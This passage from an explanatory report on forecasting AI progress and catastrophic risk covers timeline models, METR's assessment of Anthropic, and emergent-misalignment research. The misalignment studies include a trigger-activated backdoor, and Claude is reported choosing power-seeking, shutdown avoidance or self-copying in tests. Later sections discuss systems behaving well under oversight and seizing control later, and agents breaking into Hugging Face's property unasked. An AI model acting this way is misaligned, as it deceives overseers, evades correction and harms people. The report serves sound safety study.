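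The model also assumed that methods would improve on a fixed schedule however good AI became, so it had no feedback loop. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, so her two careful estimates differed by a decade even though they were based on much the same evidence.

### The models behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, centres on the feedback loop. In their scenario, AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

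In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By July 2026, they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts with a model that measures progress in *effective compute*. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute from one AI model to a later one as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computation to match the later model using the earlier model's methods. A developer that doubles its computation and finds methods that halve the computation needed for a given result has gained a factor of four. The forecasters' first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.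 To estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, they extended METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". They explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less progress than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after only ten times as much progress as the first doubling took, whereas it always stays finite if every doubling takes the same amount.

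The measurements are also becoming less precise. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that by early March a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

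In August 2026 the group added two other ways to place the milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers, and the other extrapolates revenue. Revenue can mislead, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate rises too, even though neither company's own growth rate has increased.

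The August forecasts differed little from the earlier ones. The forecasters felt somewhat more confident in the August forecasts but abandoned them less than three months later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds. METR, which took no payment, sent evaluators into the company for eleven weeks, with a combined workload of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

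It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising either. The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

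METR guessed that AI itself caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR added that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

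Readers can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also cover its analysis of bottlenecks. These findings matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

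Even the visible part depends on data that isn't public. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and kept the same pace before and after. Data on the unreleased models rules out that interpretation.

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much Anthropic's research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more computation, so methods alone could double it only by improving two to three times as fast as before. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because faster research also uses up the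 easy ideas sooner. By her estimate, doubling the pace again would take much more than twice the labour.

Her result is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but such reports are weak evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. AI has improved very much since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

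METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer and an evaluator with access to its private data could therefore disagree, months afterwards, about whether models had crossed that threshold.

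### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

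The forecasters used several methods to update their predictions, and all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

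| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
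| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but the methods are far from independent. Most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and Davidson's method assumes an explosion from the outset. The last method uses a model that had just failed a test and selects only the few runs that fit the result. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

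Ord criticizes the structure of such models. He counts the group's 2025 work among several attempts to describe the feedback loop with differential equations, commonly of the form dS/dt = c × S^r. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. If the speed of improvement is S × log(S) instead, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

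Ord also argues that these models leave out the *generation time*, which is how long each round of AI helping to build better AI takes. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, the eleventh doubling would take 2.8 months, which is shorter than some current training runs. Developers could avoid this limit for a while by improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, or by making larger jumps between models. Ord's argument is a reason to think an endless explosion less likely, but it does little to weaken the forecast for 2027, which needs only a few more years' worth of progress at the old rate.

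### Gaps in the forecasting methods

Early in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed AI forecasting for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates for advanced AI, which they took as a real signal. But forecasters of advanced AI had almost no resolved forecasts by which to measure their calibration, and the most influential models lacked independent validation. Leading benchmarks often stopped being informative within two years.

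People disagree partly because they use different definitions. In one large survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues found that even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

They recommended testing the models as adversarially as scientists test climate models, and having AI companies monitor how far AI is automating their research. They suggested that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure, which is not quite the same measure, rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August.

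### Time to test and respond

In their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that faster research need not change the rest of the world at the same speed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only tasks with checkable answers.

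Chan and colleagues are more worried, but they list some of the same constraints. Even a superhuman AI would have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains and regulators. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra suggests that people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't now disagree mainly about how quickly very capable AI would transform the physical world. Many of those who aren't worried also expect such AI within a few years, but think the transformation will take far longer.

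However, the brakes do not slow every danger equally. An AI system that breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. A virus spreads by itself, as Chan and colleagues point out, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. Slow institutions may therefore delay defence more than attack.

The pace of progress matters for a risk estimate because it determines how much time people have between a warning and the danger. Suppose that, in the table of growth rates, testers see the first signs of a dangerous ability at the seventh doubling and the ability arrives at the tenth. People would then have almost ten years to respond if r is 0.8, three years if it is 1, and 11 months if it is 1.2. A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would be in time in the first two cases and more than a year late in the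 third. Evaluators would also struggle to keep up in the fastest case. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and by the tenth doubling, software would improve by most of another doubling in that time.

Suppose also that a forecaster sees a 5% chance that society would fail to stop the process if it had three years or more, and a 50% chance if it had 11 months. With a 30% chance of the fast case, the overall probability of failure is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%. A forecaster who assumed the slower pace because it was likelier would have said 5%. If new evidence raises the chance of the fast case to 60%, the overall probability rises to 32%, even though the AI's tendencies and society's defences haven't changed.

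## Predicting how an AI system will behave

Someone who knows when AI will be able to break into a bank's network still doesn't know whether an AI system working for the bank would do it. An *ability* is what a system can do when someone sets it the task and gives it a fair chance, and a *tendency* is what it does in ordinary use. One success is enough to establish an ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. But the testers had set it that task, so the result is little evidence of what the model would do unasked. No number of harmless runs can prove that a system is harmless, because the next run may do harm.

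An AI system's tendencies matter more when its own aims conflict with what people want, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls misalignment, than when a person misuses it, because in misuse the person supplies the intention.

### Bad code and malicious answers

The best-known evidence that tendencies are hard to predict came about by accident. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying how much language models can report about themselves. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and other models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset contained 6,000 requests such as "Write a function that copies a file", each paired with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

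Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the team that fine-tuned the model had fixed the set of 48 in advance, but picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how widely the effect spread.

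Control experiments narrowed down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the effect disappeared when the team paired the same requests with secure code. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for educational purposes, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. In another version, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. That model gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

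The team also compared the model fine-tuned on insecure code with a jailbroken model, which was trained not to refuse dangerous requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, but it also gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often. Anyone who tested only for refusals would have judged it the safer of the two.

Before publishing, the researchers asked AI safety researchers who did not know the outcome to rate how surprising possible results would be. The respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When people on Twitter later called the finding obvious, Evans pointed to this survey, as *on emergent misalignment* recounts. A surprise rating isn't a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but it guards against hindsight bias.

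### How far later work explains it

Other training data has the same effect, often more strongly. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 27% to 35% for the same three kinds of advice. Harmless data can also cause it. In *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic tastes or a liking for toilet humour gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, so developers can't rule out the effect by removing harmful examples.

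The leading explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Since a reward score contains far less information than a written example, they suggest that the model already had some representation of bad character from its earlier training.

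To look for one, they compared the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. They found a component they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. On this account, a language model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and training on narrow bad data strengthens an unpleasant one. Further training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

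In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on several hundred test questions, then measured how far each question lay from the average training prompt. The closer a question was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the layer of each network where the link was strongest, which inflates the figure, but the link held across many layers. A general change of character should have affected near and distant questions alike, and when they instructed models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

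Their method uses measurements made before fine-tuning to predict which questions a misaligned model will answer worst. But researchers already knew that all the datasets they used cause misalignment, so the results don't show that anyone could have predicted the misalignment itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned the later answers will be.

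Another regularity connects bad behaviour inside the training subject with bad behaviour outside it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_out is the share on the other subject, and α and β are fitted constants. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. At 84% on medicine, the figure for repairs would be 54%.

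For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. A line fitted to four of the models and used to predict the fifth typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery. A developer who has trained a model and measured it on one subject can therefore estimate how it will behave on the other, but can't use this method before training.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which models become misaligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, each with two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned with only one seed, so the result can depend on chance. Yet Li and colleagues got clearly harmful answers from four models with around 30 billion parameters. Different tests may explain part of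 this conflict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates depend on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They consider the cause an open question, because each explanation rests on different models and data and nobody can yet test one against another.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about prevention. They found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, developers have to know what to test for to stop in time.

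*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) is the most direct test of how well AI behavior can be predicted. It includes more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception. Leading AI models did no better than chance when asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models did worse than chance when they had to predict how fine-tuning would affect themselves.

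A purpose-built forecaster did better. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model already was to it. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of cases, so always answering 22% would have scored about 0.172, which makes the improvement real but modest. Chen and colleagues measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in open conversation or as an agent.

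These experiments show that a small change in training can alter how a model tends to behave on subjects far from that of the training, and that experts failed to anticipate a large effect that a few questions were enough to reveal. None of the experiments comes close to a catastrophe. The malicious models mostly produced nasty text, and Evans called them incoherent.

### Failures too rare for testing

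Other failures could be so rare that no practical test reveals them. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

If a failure happens once in ten million uses, testers who run 10,000 tests have a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Over a billion uses, users should expect about a hundred failures, and the chance of none is e^(−100), or less than one in 10^43. Testers would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

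Finding no failures in testing sets only a loose limit on how often an AI system will fail in use. If 10,000 tests show no failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but a rate just under that would produce nearly 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That may be tolerable if the failure is a chatbot insulting someone, but even one failure is too many if it could kill millions of people.

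In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information out of a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one on another attempt. They therefore estimate the probability p that a query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether each answer was harmful. For a specific wording of a harmful answer, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to successive tokens, without waiting for the answer to appear.

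They then convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and keep the ten highest scores in the sample. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for the worst queries, the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line to the ten scores, extend it to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the result back into a probability.

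In terms of p itself, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. In this made-up example it halves, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

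A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

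They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere when given various roles, such as health assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no role in the sample has made the bad choice more likely than the good one, and in those cases the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

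The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue beyond that range, but checking would be too expensive. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. The method also requires researchers to describe the bad behaviour in advance, and few people would have thought to test a coding model for admiration of Hitler.

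### Estimating risk without a failing example

If a system fails only on one very unusual input, its behavior on other inputs may provide no evidence of the failure to extrapolate from. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating the probability of failure from the network's internal structure instead. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm.

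The researchers assume they have a detector, a second network that outputs 1 if the assistant's suggestion is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They join the two networks into one. They describe the whole range of possible inputs as a probability distribution instead of feeding in inputs one at a time. They estimate the distribution of activations this produces in the next layer, use that to estimate the distribution in the layer after it, and continue to the last layer. The estimated risk is the probability that the last layer's distribution gives to the output 1.

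Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only when 20 separate features of it are all extreme, and each is extreme for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

(1/100)^20 = 10^(−40)

No one could find a failure this rare by trying inputs. But if all 20 features always became extreme together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. The Center's researchers give an example of how their method can miss such connections. One layer of a network does a complicated calculation, and the next layer repeats it and checks that the results match. The results always match, but an estimator that has no record of where the first one came from treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

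The Center considers this layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed and says nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector. The version's estimates also failed to beat *importance sampling*, in which researchers deliberately search for inputs that cause the rare output and then correct the estimate to account for that search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* reports that importance sampling also did better on small language models, although both approaches beat ordinary random sampling.

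Since then the Center has turned to much simpler networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it reports beating random sampling on wide, untrained networks, but says it is a long way from applying such methods to the most advanced models. Trained networks are harder. In *AlgZoo*, the Center writes that merely matching random sampling on one trained network would be a major breakthrough. That network has 432 parameters, compared with 671 billion in the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment.

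The Center persists because a rough estimate might be enough to expose a system that only pretends to be safe. Such a system would cause harm on purpose when it saw a good opportunity, and it would occasionally misjudge when it had one. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action during testing might be tiny but still far higher than that of a harmless system, which could cause a complicated disaster only by accident.

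### When people are no longer in charge

Car makers can crash a test car and learn roughly what will happen in a real crash. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons why tests of AI are less informative than crash tests. AI systems may act differently when they recognise a test. Present systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine. Systems far more capable than any person would be unlike anything people have dealt with, whether or not greater intelligence makes a system less predictable.

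Karnofsky's remaining reason applies even to a system that behaves well in every situation people can arrange. He names it after King Lear, whose two daughters flatter him while he holds power and despise him once he has given them his kingdom. During development, people decide which AI systems to modify, shut down or release. Later, large numbers of capable systems might work throughout the economy with little supervision and have a real chance to take control. A system with almost any ambitious aim could have a reason to behave well during development but not later. People can't safely test how systems would behave in the later situation, because a failed test would itself be the catastrophe.

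One reply is that AI would gain power gradually. A company can let an AI system draft payments, then make small ones, then manage an account, and watch what happens at each stage. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that, for rare failures, developers could keep measuring how close a released model comes to bad behaviour and update the forecast as use grows. This would also reduce the problem of unrepresentative test queries.

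Operation without incident is stronger evidence that an AI system is safe if a dangerous system would have been likely to reveal itself early. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a system would seize control if it could, and the developer then expands the system's authority in five stages without incident. If a dangerous system had a 30% chance of revealing itself at each stage, and a safe one never caused a false alarm, the probability falls to 4%. If the chance was only 1% per stage, the probability falls only to 19%.

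A system with bad tendencies like those of the models trained on insecure code would probably reveal them quickly, since those models gave malicious answers to casual questions. But a system capable enough to wait would risk a lot for little gain if it committed a small theft early on.

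## Estimating the risk from past cases and from causal models

A single probability of catastrophe combines predictions about what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how it will behave, all of which are unreliable. Some people try to get around this by counting how similar past events turned out. Others list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call these approaches inductive and deductive. They don't think relying on a forecaster's judgement instead removes the difficulty, because a forecaster's intuitions still have to come from past cases or a theory of how things work.

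Narayanan and Kapoor's standard applies to public policy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models must be able to justify the restriction to the particular companies and users it burdens. They don't object to academics or companies using looser estimates.

### Base rates for an event without precedent

A base rate is useful only to the extent that the past cases resemble the new one, and for political events the resemblance is hard to judge. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left it. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before. He defends this method even for surprises as large as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

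Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction by AI resembles past events far less than anything Tetlock had in mind. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the source of most of the uncertainty.

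Even a long record of past cases is little help in estimating the risk of an event far more extreme than any in it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks were rarer, in a regular pattern similar to that of larger asteroid impacts. If the trend fitted to these attacks continued up to a single attack that killed everyone, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion.

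However, titotal advises against taking that figure seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the estimate extends it over about seven more. A slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed during the 50 years, with an exponent that ranged from 1.5 to 3, and extrapolating that far with those two values gives answers more than a billion times apart. Deaths caused by AI would be an even worse basis for an estimate, because there are far fewer of them and they involve present systems rather than the ones people fear.

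### Inventions and rival species

An estimate of the risk from past cases depends heavily on the reference class. The estimate is lower if AI is compared with major inventions, none of which has ended humanity, than if it is compared with a more intelligent rival species, since many species that met one have disappeared.

A standard way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in s of n past cases, the chance that it occurs in the next case is

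(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a forecaster lists 50 major inventions, from the plough to nuclear weapons. None caused human extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at 1/52, or 1.9%. With a list of 1,000 inventions, the chance is 0.1%, so the estimate depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the history of technology.

The other class consists of the humans who already lived in Europe and Asia when *Homo sapiens* spread there. They included at least four kinds: Neanderthals, Denisovans, and the small humans of the islands of Flores and Luzon. All four are extinct, so the rule gives 5/6, or 83%. However, researchers still argue about how far *Homo sapiens* caused the extinctions, and a wider class would give a lower figure, since most mammal species that have encountered people still exist.

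The record of inventions is the larger sample, but it can't include an invention that ended humanity, because nobody would be alive to record it. Any living observer will find no human extinction in the record, however dangerous inventions are. This gap matters less for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the survivors would remember it. No invention has yet killed that many people within a few years.

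A better reason for preferring one class would be that its cases involve the same process as AI. Inventions have been survivable partly because they had no aims and people decided how to use them. The other human species faced a rival that they hadn't designed, that pursued its own aims and that needed the same land and food. AI has features of both. People build it, train it and can still switch it off, but AI agents choose many of their own steps, and later systems may be more capable than their makers. Choosing a class on this basis requires judging whether such systems would act more like tools or more like rivals, which is what the forecaster hoped to learn from the base rate.

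Mixing the two classes doesn't solve this. A forecaster who gives 90% of the weight to inventions (at 1.9%) and 10% to rival species (at 83%) gets a risk of 10%. Weights of 99% and 1% give 2.7%, and equal weights give 43%. The historical counts are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the weights, which the forecaster had to guess.

New evidence could change how much weight each comparison gets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's property without instructions, which no plough or steam engine ever did. That is some reason to give past inventions less weight, but nobody knows how much less. Comparing AI with past cases is more useful for identifying what kept people safe then, so that they can check whether it will still work.

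### Probabilities from theory

A forecaster who has a reliable theory does not need past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes works out that a suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes can calculate that the chance of catching him is exactly two-thirds.

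Nobody understands AI development as well as the motion of asteroids. The closest thing to a theory is a calculation such as biological anchors, which uses the computing power of the brain to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions far weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts, and add that such calculations don't address loss of control.

Engineers often estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that have, a method between a full theory and a simple count of past cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts started from damage to a reactor's core, worked back to the combinations of failed components, human errors and outside events that could cause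 it, and gave each a probability. This works if engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to break down the risk from AI in this way is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He set out six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

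| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and have advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
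| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with serious effects | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. The term includes both extinction and a permanent loss of control that people survive, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

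A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the separate steps, but small changes to them would have been enough. Raising both 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% figures to 46% would make the product 10.4%. No one has evidence precise enough to distinguish 40% from 46% on any of these questions.

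AI companies now deploy agents that plan and act for themselves, which makes the first two steps much more likely than they looked in 2021. Treating those two steps as certain raises the overall estimate to 9.9%, the product of the other four probabilities. The remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain a failure.

If one person puts the total risk at 5% and another at 50%, breaking it into steps lets them find the step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. But the total can be badly wrong even when the estimate for each step seems reasonable.

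### Dependent steps, long chains and other routes

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives about 1.6% overall. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how the stages were connected. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that will help in the fifth, so the later probabilities should have been well above 50%.

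Carlsmith's method allows for such connections, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying them therefore gives the exact probability that all the steps happen, provided each one is right. But these conditions are hard to imagine properly. By the fifth step, AI systems have already evaded their developers' safeguards and done serious damage, which suggests that they are capable and that people are bad at controlling them. Someone who pictures today's systems and safeguards will give too low a figure. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely, since a serious failure might frighten governments into acting.

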